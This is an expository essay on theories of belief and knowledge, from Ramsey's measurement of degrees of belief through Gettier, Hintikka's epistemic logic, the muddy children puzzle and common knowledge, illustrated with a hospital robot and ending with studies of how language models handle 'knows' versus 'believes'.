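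The observer has to know what the traveller wants before using his behaviour to measure what he believes. If the wrong road led to a pleasant inn worth 4 to him, the same walk would mean that p = 1 − 3/6 = 0.5. But there is usually no better evidence of what he wants than his behaviour.

### Measuring value and belief together

The traditional way to measure a belief is to offer bets and see what odds the person accepts. Ramsey considered this sound in principle but inexact. A second £100 is usually worth less to someone than the first, so the odds she accepts in pounds may not match the strength of her belief. Those odds can also depend on whether she enjoys or dislikes gambling.

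Suppose we want to know how strongly a nurse believes that the main lift is out of order. Ramsey's solution was to measure her values first, using a proposition that she believes to degree ½ and doesn't care about for its own sake. He called such a proposition "ethically neutral". The proposition that her football team will win would not do, because "£200 if they win" would combine the money with her pleasure at the result. For most people, the proposition that a coin will land heads will do.

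1. We offer her £200 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, or the reverse. She would rather have £200 than nothing but doesn't mind which offer she gets. Her degree of belief in heads is therefore ½.
2. We choose a scale on which nothing is worth 0 and £200 is worth 8. She considers £80 for certain exactly as good as £200 on heads, so £80 is worth 4.
3. She considers £30 for certain exactly as good as £80 on heads, so £30 is worth 2.
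4. Finally, she considers £30 for certain exactly as good as £200 if the main lift is out of order and nothing if it is working.

Her degree of belief is the value of the certain sum divided by the value of the prize, 2/8 or 0.25. If losing were worth something other than 0, we would subtract that value from both values before dividing. Using the amounts of money instead would give 30/200, or 0.15, which underestimates her confidence.

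The method assumes that people choose whatever has the highest expected value. Ramsey knew that psychologists had abandoned the theory behind this assumption, but he thought the theory could be useful even if false, like Newton's mechanics. Later experiments showed that many people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain, which would distort steps 2 and 3. The coin offers are still gambles, so the method does not fully remove the effect of a taste for gambling.

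Ramsey derived the laws of probability from his axioms and called them laws of consistency for partial beliefs. Someone who breaks them can be made to lose money whatever happens. Suppose a man believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain and to degree 0.6 that it won't. When the sums are small, he will pay £6 for a ticket that pays £10 if it rains and another £6 for one that pays £10 if it doesn't. He spends £12 and gets back £10 whether or not it rains, so he is certain to lose £2.

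Beliefs can be consistent and still badly wrong, so Ramsey added a standard for the habits that produce them. If someone habitually expects toadstools of a certain kind to be inedible, the best degree of belief that any one of them is inedible equals the proportion of that kind that are inedible. He later also based his account of knowledge on reliable ways of forming beliefs.

### The chicken and the caterpillars

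In the symposium *Facts and Propositions* (1927), Ramsey and G. E. Moore discussed what it is to judge that something is so. Ramsey remarked that we could say a chicken believes a certain sort of caterpillar to be poisonous, and mean only that it avoids such caterpillars because of unpleasant experiences. Avoiding them is useful if they are poisonous, because the chicken escapes a stomach ache, but not if they are edible, because it misses a good dinner. Ramsey suggested that any set of actions that is useful if and only if p is the case might be called a belief that p.

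Ramsey then set such beliefs aside and turned to beliefs expressed in words, which he described as words accompanied by a feeling. He wrote that the importance of these beliefs, too, lies in their causes and especially their effects. But he held that to say it is true that Caesar was murdered is just to say that Caesar was murdered, and he did not define truth as usefulness.

J. T. Whyte and other philosophers later turned the remark about the chicken into a theory of what determines the content of a belief. In *Ramsey's Principle Re-Situated*, Dokic and Engel (2004) state the theory's main claim, that the content of a belief is the condition that guarantees the success of actions based on it, whatever the agent wants. Suppose engineers discover an unlabelled state in the hospital robot. In this state, the robot uses the service lift to take medicine up to the fourth floor and laundry down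 to the basement. The goals differ, but both trips succeed if the lift is working, so the state seems to be the belief that the lift is working.

Robert Brandom objected that ignorance can ruin an action as easily as error. A thirsty man reaches for a glass of water that someone has glued to the table. His belief that it contains water is true, but he doesn't get his drink. To blame his failure on a false belief, we would have to say that he believed the glass was not glued down, when he had never considered the matter. John Perry added that the man would also need beliefs about gravity, because on the Moon the water might end up on his face.

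One response is that true beliefs guarantee success only in normal conditions. Dokic and Engel prefer to say that the man has implicit beliefs about the glue and the gravity, in the sense that his experience of acting would justify these beliefs if he formed them. This preserves the principle but requires an endless number of beliefs, rather like the endless exceptions McCarthy and Hayes met when they tried to guarantee a telephone conversation. For a machine, it seems better to state the normal conditions, which an engineer has to do anyway.

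The theory also covers only full beliefs. Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not may cancel a picnic, but neither rain nor dry weather would show that she was right to be half sure. Dokic and Engel reply that a belief must have content before anyone can ask how strong it is.

### Defining beliefs and desires together

R. B. Braithwaite proposed a dispositional theory of belief in 1932, according to which to believe p is to be disposed to act as if p were true. Gilbert Ryle's example of thin ice shows why no short list of actions can define such a disposition. A man who believes that the ice on a lake is thin may keep off it and warn the children away. If he wants his enemy dead, he may also recommend that his enemy walk across.

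Roderick Chisholm made this into a general objection in 1957. A belief leads to action only in combination with other beliefs and desires, so a definition of belief that omits them fails for some people, such as those who enjoy the rain. Adding them makes the definition circular, because it then uses the words "believes" and "wants" to explain what believing is.

Functionalists reply that we can define all these states at once. The method, which David Lewis applied to the mind, uses a device that Ramsey invented for the terms of scientific theories. We first write down how the states cause one another, how perception causes them and how they cause actions. Then we replace each word for a mental state with a letter. A very small example would be:

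There are states X and Y such that seeing drops on the window causes X, remembering a soaking causes Y, and X and Y together cause taking an umbrella.

The sentence contains neither "believe" nor "want", but anyone in whom X and Y play these roles believes that it is raining and wants to stay dry. The circle disappears because the roles define both states together, just as x + y = 10 and x − y = 2 together fix both numbers, although neither equation fixes them alone. A real definition would need far more roles, and functionalists rarely write them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists four that they often mention: perception in good conditions causes beliefs, beliefs cause other beliefs by inference, beliefs combine with desires to cause intentions, and beliefs lead to sincere assertions.

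This also helps with the objection Engel considers most pressing for Braithwaite. An actor playing a poisoned king behaves as if he had drunk poison, but he doesn't draw the further conclusions he would if he believed it, and he doesn't ask for a doctor after the curtain falls. Functionalists can also say that a secretive person has a belief he never acts on, because it still affects what he thinks. An example is a Muscovite in 1937 who privately condemned Stalin's purges.

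Things made of different materials can have the same functional role. A hard drive can be steel or plastic as long as it stores and returns data. Similarly, a robot's record of the broken lift could be a belief if enough of the right causes and effects connect it to the rest of the robot. It is hard to say how many are enough, and the theory doesn't specify this.

### Beliefs as stored representations

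Many philosophers think that a belief must be something in the believer's head. On their view, a person who learns that garden snails are hermaphrodites stores a representation of this fact, an inner state that stands for it and can be right or wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most contemporary philosophers of mind largely accept this view.

According to Jerry Fodor, people think in an inner language. To believe that dogs bite is to have a sentence of this language with that meaning, stored where reasoning and planning can use it. His main argument is that sentences whose parts can be rearranged would explain two abilities. Anyone who can think that the nurse called the engineer can also think that the engineer called the nurse, and people can form any number of thoughts they have never had before. But maps would also explain these abilities, and they are easier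 to keep up to date. If someone moves a mountain on a map, its distance from every town changes immediately, whereas a list of sentences stays out of date until someone works out the consequences. However, a sentence can easily leave open how many lakes lie east of the mountain, which is hard to do on a map.

Fred Dretske's account of representation starts from what a state has the function of indicating. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and, in the northern hemisphere, lead them down to water with little oxygen, where they thrive. The magnets represent the direction of such water because their function is to indicate it, so they can misrepresent it if somebody holds a bar magnet nearby. Dretske did not think that the bacteria have beliefs. He thought beliefs require many such systems that work together and are partly acquired by learning,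 though he regarded the exact boundary as a matter of terminology.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the disagreement with dispositional theories through a being called Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, and behaves in every way like his neighbours. A dispositionalist can conclude from this behaviour alone that he believes a field goal is worth three points. For Fodor, it depends on what is inside Rudolfo. For others, such as Daniel Dennett, it depends on how well an observer can interpret and predict Rudolfo's behaviour by ascribing beliefs to him. Functionalism is compatible with both the dispositionalist's answer and Fodor's, because the state that plays the causal role of a belief may or may not be a representation.

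People believe far more than they could have stored, which favours the view that beliefs are dispositions. Believing that the hospital lift is not made of cheese, for instance, seems to require only a disposition to say so when asked. The view that beliefs are stored representations is better at explaining why someone behaves in many suitable ways after hearing one piece of news, which a list of dispositions only describes. An engineer can look up the stored record in a conventional robot, but nobody has labelled one in a language model, so researchers have to search its activations, for example with probes.

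### Probabilities in machines

Robot designers have put degrees of belief to practical use. A common model for acting on incomplete information, the partially observable Markov decision process, gives an agent a probability for each state the world might be in. Engineers call this set of probabilities the agent's belief state. The agent updates it after each action and observation, and chooses actions by their expected value over time.

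Suppose the hospital robot's belief state gives a probability of 0.7 that the main lift is working. That lift takes 2 minutes if it works, but if it doesn't, the robot has to turn back, and the trip takes 12. The service lift always takes 6. The main lift's expected time is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 12 = 5 minutes, so the robot heads for it. On the way, its camera detects a porter turning back from the main lift. Porters do this 10 per cent of the time when the lift works and 60 per cent of the time when it doesn't. The new probability that the lift is working is:

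(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.07/0.25 = 0.28

The expected time by the main lift is now 9.2 minutes, so the robot switches to the service lift. Before it saw the porter, it could have gone to check a status screen. Knowing the truth would have cut its expected time from 5 minutes to 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 6 = 3.2. By the same calculation as for Ramsey's traveller, a detour of up to 1.8 minutes was therefore worth making.

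Engel describes Ramsey's measurement procedure as the basis of all modern Bayesian decision theory. This is fair as an account of the ideas, but most of them reached engineers by other routes. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) showed how to derive numerical values from preferences between gambles with given probabilities. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) derived values and degrees of belief together, as Ramsey had. Savage cited Ramsey but built mainly on von Neumann and Morgenstern and on Bruno de Finetti, an Italian mathematician who had arrived at degrees of belief independently of Ramsey.

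| Idea | In Ramsey's work | Main route to designers |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing by expected value | Assumed as a law of psychology | From Daniel Bernoulli (1738) through von Neumann and Morgenstern |
| Numerical values from preferences | Derived in 1926 | Von Neumann and Morgenstern, who rediscovered it |
| Degrees of belief from choices | Derived in 1926 | De Finetti and Savage |
| Revising probabilities on new evidence | Stated laws for conditional degrees of belief | From Thomas Bayes (1763) through statistics and control engineering |
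| The worth of finding out before acting | The crossroads, and a proof first printed in 1990 | Statisticians and decision analysts from the 1950s on |

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, gives a similar history for values, crediting Ramsey with first deriving them from preferences but noting that its own axioms are closer in form to von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Ramsey's clearest direct influence was on psychology and philosophy. Suppes reports that he and Donald Davidson used Ramsey's method extensively in theoretical and experimental work in the 1950s.

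Representing beliefs as probabilities lets a machine act sensibly without being certain of anything, but someone has to specify the possible states, the values and the probabilities of each observation. If nobody listed "the lift works but is full of beds" as a state, the robot can't assign it a probability.

The two theories of belief can disagree even about a robot of this kind, whose stored representation also guides its actions. Suppose the memory holds a probability of 0.7 for the main lift, but an error in the route planner halves the 10 minutes of extra delay whenever the robot compares lifts. The main lift's expected time becomes 2 + 0.3 × 5 = 3.5 minutes, the same as a sound planner would compute with a probability of 0.85. If the robot's other choices show that it treats delay normally, Ramsey's method will give its degree of belief as 0.85. Fodor would presumably say 0.7, the number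 the robot stores and reports if a nurse asks. An engineer needs 0.85 to predict which lift the robot will take, and the stored 0.7 to find the fault.

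## Knowledge: what it adds to true belief, and its logic

If beliefs matter because people act on them, it is hard to see what knowledge adds to a true belief. Plato raised this problem in the *Meno*. A man who has never been to Larissa but has a correct opinion about which road leads there will guide his friends just as well as someone who knows the way, yet people value knowledge more highly. Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which supposedly ran away unless somebody tied them down. A true opinion is useful while a person keeps it, but he may not keep it for long. If the road to Larissa starts by bending the wrong way, the man with a mere opinion may turn back, while someone who has worked out why it is the right road will carry on.

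The same question applies to the hospital robot's record that the main lift is working. If the record is true, the robot will reach the fourth floor whether the record came from a sensor or is a default value. But if the lift breaks down, a sensor will correct the record, while a default value will stay as it was.

### Justified true belief

In the *Theaetetus*, Plato considers and rejects defining knowledge as true judgement. A clever lawyer may persuade a jury of the truth about a robbery that only an eyewitness could know about, and the jurors then judge correctly without knowing. Socrates next considers whether knowledge is true judgement with an "account", but he never finds a satisfactory explanation of what an account is. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, trace the idea that knowledge needs some kind of justification back at least to this discussion.

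In its twentieth-century form, the analysis has three conditions. A person knows that p if and only if:

- p is true,
- she believes that p, and
- she is justified in believing that p.

The justification condition excludes William's lucky guess about the coin, but not an example that Bertrand Russell published in 1948. A man looks at a clock, not realising that it has stopped, just when it happens to show the right time. Russell used the case to show that a true belief may not be knowledge. But the man has a good reason for his belief, since clocks are usually right, so the example counts against the longer definition too.

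Edmund Gettier's three-page paper "Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?" (1963) made famous the objection that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket, though he doesn't know either fact. His belief is true, and he deduced it from something he had strong evidence for. But he doesn't know it, because his own success and his own coins make it true, and his evidence was about Jones.

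Gettier's argument assumes that someone can be justified in believing something false, and that she is then also justified in believing whatever she correctly deduces from it. Requiring evidence that rules out all error would avoid the counterexample, but then people would know very little. Gettier cases can also be more ordinary than the one about the coins. If the robot's lift sensor is stuck on "working" and the lift happens to be working, the robot's record is true and comes from a source that its designers had good reason to trust.

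### Reliable processes and testable sensors

Frank Ramsey had proposed a different condition in 1929, in a short note called "Knowledge". According to *Ramsey's Reliabilism* (Tang, 2025), he held that a belief is knowledge if it is true, certain and "obtained by a reliable process". By "certain" he meant practically certain, as the paper's preprint explains, so the process need not be infallible. Ramsey added that any other beliefs it depends on must also be true. This requirement handles Gettier's case, published more than thirty years later, because Smith reached his conclusion through the false belief that Jones would get the job. It works less well for the stopped clock, since someone who glances at a clock may have no separate belief that it is going.

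A reliability condition on knowledge suits machines because a machine can meet it without being able to defend its beliefs. The designer doesn't have to decide what would count as a reason for a robot, and can measure a sensor's reliability by comparing its readings with the facts.

Suppose an engineer tests the lift sensor and finds that it gives the right reading 98 per cent of the time, both when the lift is working and when it isn't. In this hospital, the lift is out of order 1 per cent of the time. The results of 10,000 checks would then be, on average:

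| | Lift working | Lift out of order | Share of these readings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads "working" | 9,702 | 2 | 99.98% |
| Sensor reads "out of order" | 198 | 98 | 33% |

The robot could plausibly know from this sensor that the lift is working, but not that it is out of order, because two out of three "out of order" readings are false alarms. In a building where the lift was broken half the time, both readings would be right 98 per cent of the time. Reliability therefore depends on the surroundings as well as the device, and a designer who tests a sensor only in the laboratory may get the wrong figure for its reliability in use.

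Whether a process counts as reliable also depends on how one describes it. The man in Russell's example was reading a clock, which is a reliable way to tell the time, but he was also reading a stopped clock, which is not. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and it has no agreed solution. Engineers face a version of it when they decide whether to average a sensor's errors over all conditions or to report them separately for, say, dusty corridors. They can choose whichever division predicts errors best, but then the sensor's reliability depends partly on what they want to predict.

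Ramsey applied the same idea to degrees of belief, as in his toadstool example. Tang connects this with calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 80 per cent of the days for which she announces a probability of 0.8, and likewise for every other probability she announces. But calibration isn't enough. If it rains in Bali on 70 per cent of days, a forecaster who announces 0.7 every morning without looking at the sky is perfectly calibrated and almost useless. Tang proposes that the degree of belief should match the frequency given the evidence it is based on, and that no fuller evidence the person has should support a different number.

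Plato's question about value also applies to reliable sources. Linda Zagzebski pointed out that a good cup of espresso tastes no better for having come from a reliable machine. Likewise, a reliable source seems to add nothing to a belief that is already true. Alvin Goldman and Erik Olsson replied that someone who got a true belief from a reliable source is likely to get more true beliefs in future, because the source will usually still be there. This seems right for the robot. On today's trip, a true reading from a good sensor is worth no more than a lucky guess, but the hospital pays for the sensor because the robot will need it on later trips.

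### Hintikka's logic of knowledge

In *Knowledge and Belief* (1962), the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka studied what follows from saying that somebody knows something. His main idea is that a person knows that p if p holds in every situation compatible with what she knows. Suppose the robot has learned that the service lift is working but has heard nothing about the main lift. Two situations are compatible with this, one in which both lifts work and one in which only the service lift does. The service lift works in both, so the robot knows that it works, but the main lift works in only one, so the robot doesn't know whether it works. Robert Moore later used Hintikka's idea in his work on planning.

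Write Kp for "the agent knows that p", → for "if … then" and ¬ for "not". The usual principles are these:

| Principle | In words | In symbols | Does it hold for belief? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | Whatever one knows is true | Kp → p | No |
| Closure | If one knows that p, and knows that p implies q, one knows that q | (Kp and K(p → q)) → Kq | Kept in the standard logic |
| Positive introspection | If one knows something, one knows that one knows it | Kp → KKp | Kept |
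| Negative introspection | If one doesn't know something, one knows that one doesn't | ¬Kp → K¬Kp | Kept |
| Necessitation | If p is provable, one knows that p | From p, infer Kp | Kept |

People can believe what is false, so a logic of belief has to drop the truth principle. Logicians usually replace it with the weaker requirement that nobody believes both p and not-p. This is an ideal too, since people sometimes have contradictory beliefs without noticing.

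Negative introspection is more plausible for belief than for knowledge. Suppose the robot's sensor has jammed at "working", the lift is broken, and the robot believes that it knows the lift is working. The robot doesn't know this, because the lift is broken, but it also doesn't know that it doesn't know. Hintikka rejected the principle for knowledge. Computer scientists often accept it, for reasons that depend on how they define a computer's knowledge.

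### Three children, two of them muddy

The logic becomes more interesting when agents reason about what others know. The standard example is the muddy children puzzle. *History of the Muddy Children Puzzle* (van Ditmarsch, 2026) traces it to an 1823 edition of Rabelais. A footnote in that edition describes a party game in which two players secretly blacken their fingers with burnt cork and pinch their neighbours' faces. Each victim laughs at the others without realising that his own face is black. John McCarthy later wrote a version about wise men with spots on their foreheads, and in the 1980s the puzzle became a standard example in computer science.

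Of three children, Alice and Bob have mud on their foreheads and Carol doesn't. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not their own. Their father says, "At least one of you is muddy", and then asks repeatedly, "Do any of you know whether you are muddy?" The children reason perfectly and answer truthfully and at the same time. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) traces the puzzle by counting the situations that remain possible. Three letters represent each situation, with M for muddy and C for clean, in the order Alice, Bob, Carol, so the actual one is MMC.

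| Event | Situations ruled out | Situations left |
|---|---|---|
| Before the father speaks | None | 8 |
| He says that at least one child is muddy | CCC | 7 |
| First question: nobody knows | MCC, CMC, CCM | 4 |
| Second question: Alice and Bob know, Carol doesn't | MMM, MCM, CMM | 1 |

The first "no" rules out three situations because a child who was the only muddy one would have seen two clean faces and known at once. When the father asks again, Alice sees that Bob is muddy and Carol is clean, so the situation must be MMC or CMC. The first "no" ruled out CMC, so she knows that she is muddy. Bob reasons in the same way. Carol sees two muddy faces and can't tell whether the situation is MMC or MMM. But in MMM nobody would have known yet, so once Alice and Bob answer, Carol knows that she is clean and can say so at the third question. In general, if m children are muddy, they all find out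 at question m, and the clean ones at the next.

The father's statement is needed even though every child could already see at least one muddy face. Without it, all eight situations would remain possible. In each of them, no child could tell whether her own face was muddy, so the answer "no" would rule nothing out, however often he asked.

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, explain what the father's statement adds. Alice already knew that somebody was muddy, because she could see Bob. But for all she knew, her own face was clean, in which case Bob would have seen no mud. So she didn't know that Bob knew that somebody was muddy until the father announced it publicly. Telling each child privately would not have helped.

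### Common knowledge and the two generals

After the announcement, every child knows that somebody is muddy, every child knows that every child knows it, and so on without end. This is called common knowledge. The philosopher David Lewis analysed it in *Convention* (1969) to explain how people can rely on one another to follow a convention. A red traffic light works partly because drivers know what it means and know that other drivers know it too.

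Halpern and Moses arrange a group's knowledge in levels. At the lowest level, knowledge of a fact is distributed among the members, which means that someone who knew everything they know between them would know the fact. For example, if one robot knows that alarm 7 is sounding and another knows that alarm 7 means a broken lift, they have distributed knowledge that a lift is broken, although neither knows it. At the next level someone knows the fact, then everyone knows it, then everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on, with common knowledge at the top. In the muddy children puzzle, two muddy children can eventually work out that they are muddy if everyone knows that everyone knows there is mud. For 20 muddy children to do so, the phrase "everyone knows that" has to occur 20 times.

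Some tasks require the top level, common knowledge. In the coordinated attack problem, which the computer scientist Jim Gray described in 1978, two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but if only one attacks, he will lose. Neither will attack unless he is sure that the other will, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows, so B sends a confirmation. It arrives too, but B doesn't know that it has, so A would have to confirm the confirmation. Each message that arrives adds only one level of knowledge, so no finite number of messages can produce common knowledge, which requires every level.

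The proof that the generals can never attack is by contradiction. Suppose some plan works, and choose one that requires as few delivered messages as possible. It requires at least one, because the generals have no plan to attack if no messages are delivered. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he must attack either way. The generals always attack together, so the other general must also attack even if the last message doesn't arrive. The plan would therefore work without that message, which contradicts our choice of a plan that requires as few as possible.

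Halpern and Moses derive this from two more general results. Whenever the generals attack under a correct plan, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. And where messages may get lost, sending messages can't make anything common knowledge that would not have been common knowledge anyway. (If everyone has access to the same clock, it does become common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock.)

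Designers of computer networks work around this result by accepting weaker guarantees. If each messenger has a 90 per cent chance of getting through, A can send ten at once and attack regardless, while B attacks if at least one arrives. If the messengers succeed or fail independently, the chance that A attacks alone is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. Halpern and Moses describe other weaker states, which allow all the computers in a network to act eventually, or within a fixed time of one another. These are often good enough, and knowing the result saves designers from searching for a perfect protocol.

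### What a computer in a network knows

Engineers already used the word "know" informally before Halpern and Moses defined it. They would say that once a sender receives an acknowledgement, it knows that the packet of data has arrived and can delete its copy. The engineers' formal proofs did not mention knowledge and were often hard to follow.

Halpern and Moses start from the set of all possible runs of a system, each of which is a complete history of what every computer does. At each moment a computer has a view, which may be everything it has sent and received so far or only the present contents of its memory. It knows a fact if the fact is true whenever it has that view, in any possible run. After the sender receives an acknowledgement, it has a view that occurs only after the packet has arrived, so it knows that the packet has arrived. Halpern and Moses write that this approach is closely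 related to Hintikka's, which documents a link between philosophy and engineering, although they adapted the idea considerably.

All five principles in the table hold for this kind of knowledge. Negative introspection holds because what a computer knows depends only on its view, which is the same in all the situations it can't tell apart. If it doesn't know something in one of those situations, it doesn't know it in any of them.

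The definition also applies to the jammed sensor. Suppose the possible runs include one in which the sensor is stuck at "working" and the lift is broken. The robot then doesn't know that the lift is working when a jammed sensor gives that reading, as Gettier's readers would expect. But it doesn't know this when a perfect sensor gives the reading either, because its view is the same. Most philosophers would say that someone who reads a working clock knows the time, even though clocks sometimes stop. A designer can get the same answer for the sensor only by leaving jammed sensors out of the possible runs, and then the definition doesn't cover the cases in which one jams. This is acceptable in engineering, where a proof that a protocol works always assumes a list of possible faults. As an account of ordinary knowledge, the definition is too strict if the list includes jammed sensors and too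 lenient if it omits them.

The approach has produced new designs as well as impossibility proofs. Cynthia Dwork and Moses considered computers that must all reach the same decision in the same round of messages, although some may crash. They worked out when the necessary common knowledge first becomes available and used this to design a protocol that decides as early as any protocol could, whatever the pattern of crashes.

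### Knowing every consequence

The most common objection to Hintikka's logic, known as the problem of logical omniscience, is that it implies that agents know every logical consequence of what they know. If q follows logically from p, then q holds in every situation in which p holds, so an agent who knows that p also knows that q, however long the proof. Anyone who knows the rules of chess would therefore know whether White can force a win. Many secret codes rely on numbers that are the product of two primes and too large for anybody to factorise. In this logic, an eavesdropper who knows such a number would also know its factors, and so would know how to read the messages.

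Hintikka recognised this difficulty and replied that if q follows from p, someone who says she knows p but not q can't defend what she says, because another person could bring her to accept q by argument alone. On this reading, the logic describes what her knowledge commits her to. The reading is coherent, but the logic then no longer explains behaviour, because the eavesdropper can't read a message using factors that his knowledge commits him to but that he hasn't worked out.

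Halpern and Moses accept that their definition ascribes knowledge to a computer that may be unaware of it and may never compute it. This doesn't weaken proofs of impossibility, because if generals who know every consequence of their messages can't coordinate an attack, generals who reason less well can't either. Proofs that a task can be done are less reliable, because the protocol may require a conclusion that the computer would take a century to reach. The solution to the muddy children puzzle also depends on perfect reasoning. Alice learns from Bob's silence only if she knows that he would have spoken up if he had worked out the answer, and she learns very little if he might just be slow.

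Other researchers changed the logic itself. In 1984, Hector Levesque separated explicit belief, which the agent has in mind, from implicit belief, which includes everything that follows from it. For explicit belief, he allowed situations that leave some questions open and situations that are contradictory. A robot can then explicitly believe that alarm 7 is on, and that the lift is broken if alarm 7 is on, without explicitly believing that the lift is broken, because it considers a situation in which the alarm is both on and off. The logic makes some kinds of reasoning fast enough for a computer. Oddly, though, the agent can miss this simple inference but never misses a consequence that follows in this weaker logic, however complicated.

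In 1988 Ronald Fagin and Halpern proposed adding awareness. An agent explicitly knows something if it knows it in Hintikka's sense and is also aware of it, where awareness is a list of sentences attached to each situation. The eavesdropper doesn't explicitly know that 8,051 is 83 × 97 because that sentence isn't on his list. This approach can describe any pattern of ignorance, but only because the list can contain anything. It might include "the lift is slow and full" and leave out "the lift is full and slow". The logic doesn't provide a theory of what people or programs become aware of, so someone has to supply one.

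Limiting an agent's reasoning gives a more realistic picture. In Kurt Konolige's deduction model of belief, from the 1980s, an agent has a stock of sentences and a possibly incomplete set of inference rules, and it believes only what it can derive from the sentences with those rules. One can also limit the number of steps. A program that divides 8,051 by the primes in ascending order finds the factor 83 at the 23rd attempt, so with a limit of 20 divisions it doesn't know the factors. Another program may start just below the square root of 8,051, about 89.7, and work down through the primes. It finds 83 at the second attempt, after 89. What an agent knows therefore depends on the details of its program, and a result about one program may not apply to another. Hintikka's logic avoids this difficulty because it leaves out how agents reason, so it seems sensible to use his logic to work out what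 can be concluded from the available information, and a step-by-step model to predict what a particular machine will do.

### Do language models keep "knows" and "believes" apart?

In the logic, the truth principle distinguishes "know" from "believe". "Mary knows that the lift is working" implies that the lift is working, but "Mary believes that the lift is working" doesn't. When a language model answers questions about people, its answers have to reflect this difference, and it has to be able to report someone's belief even when its information shows that the belief is false.

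*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test for this called KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation). It has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, built from 1,000 statements, half true and half false. In some tasks, the model has to say whether a statement is true. In others, a user writes "I believe that p. Do I believe that p?", and the right answer is always yes, even when p is false. Other tasks use the beliefs of someone other than the user, such as Mary.

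Suzgun and colleagues published results for 24 models in November 2025. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) summarises them for models released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o, and for older ones:

| | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at verifying true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy at verifying false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
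| How much less likely to acknowledge a false "I believe" than a true one | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Drop in accuracy for false beliefs of other people | 1.6% | 15.5% |

The contrast between "I" and "Mary" is the most informative result. According to Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief*, newer models scored 95 per cent on other people's false beliefs and 62.6 per cent on the user's own. If these models could not represent false beliefs, they should have failed in both cases. In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), the co-author James Zou describes telling ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. ChatGPT replies that the idea is a myth, which is correct but doesn't answer his question. Developers train models to correct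 their users' mistakes.

A retest by Nguyen and Salim (2026), *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, supports this explanation. They asked ten models with publicly available weights the "Do I believe it?" question, both with "believe" and with 17 other expressions in its place. With "believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true statements than for false ones. With "vaguely remember", the gap was 50 points, while with "seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false statements. When the user claimed to be between 0 and 80 per cent confident, the five largest models answered at least 73 per cent of the questions correctly. At 100 per cent confidence, their accuracy on false statements fell by between 18 and 48 points, so the models seem more likely to correct users who sound sure.

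Nguyen and Salim then looked at the models' written reasoning. In about 43 per cent of a sample, the model mainly checked whether the statement was true. When it did this with a false statement, it gave the right answer only 25 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent otherwise. To find out whether the checking caused the mistakes, they added an instruction to the question. Averaged over "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain", accuracy on false statements changed as follows:

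| Instruction | Accuracy on false statements |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| The model must check the facts | 37.2% |
| The model may check the facts | 56.8% |
| The model must not check the facts | 80.7% |

Nguyen and Salim conclude that the models can do the task but confuse it with another one. This is probably right, but the correct answer to every one of these questions is yes, so an instruction that only made the models more likely to answer yes would also have raised their scores. Questions such as "I believe that p. Do I not believe that p?" would separate the two explanations, but they leave these for future work. They also tried making ten models pay less attention to the statement while answering. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, then acknowledged 71 per cent of false beliefs instead of 59, and was still almost as good at judging whether the statements were true, so it hadn't simply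 started to answer yes more often. The method had little or no such effect on the other nine. Nguyen and Salim tested none of the leading commercial models.

People often use "thinks" to suggest that someone may be wrong. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* reports on 41 models with public weights and on human readers. Both groups were more inclined to attribute a false belief to John after reading "John thinks" than after reading only where he looked for something. A model can learn this usage from text without any general account of what knowledge is.

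### Language models and the muddy children

Reasoning about who knows what is a harder test than repeating a stated belief. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) tested nine models on the muddy children puzzle with ten children, and on versions about other subjects, such as gymnasts who have or haven't reached a final. In the standard form, every child sees all the others, and a simple formula gives the answer. If k children are muddy and the father says that at least q are, the muddy ones find out that they are muddy at question k − q + 1.

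Four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were almost perfect at this, even in the unfamiliar stories. Gabay and colleagues then let each child see only some of the others, chosen at random. With this change, the formula no longer works, and the models have to rule out situations step by step. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's score fell from 1.00 to 0.34 in the classic stories and to 0.56 in the unfamiliar ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell to 0.50 and 0.60, respectively.

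Gabay and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had been matching the puzzle to a familiar pattern. That is plausible, especially since GPT-5 did worse when the story was famous. But the new version is also much harder. Even after the father says that at least eight of the ten children are muddy, 56 situations remain, and one has to work out what each child would know in each of them. The other five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, did no better than chance even on the standard puzzle. They had to write their answer before any explanation, which puts a model at a great disadvantage if it hasn't done its reasoning beforehand.

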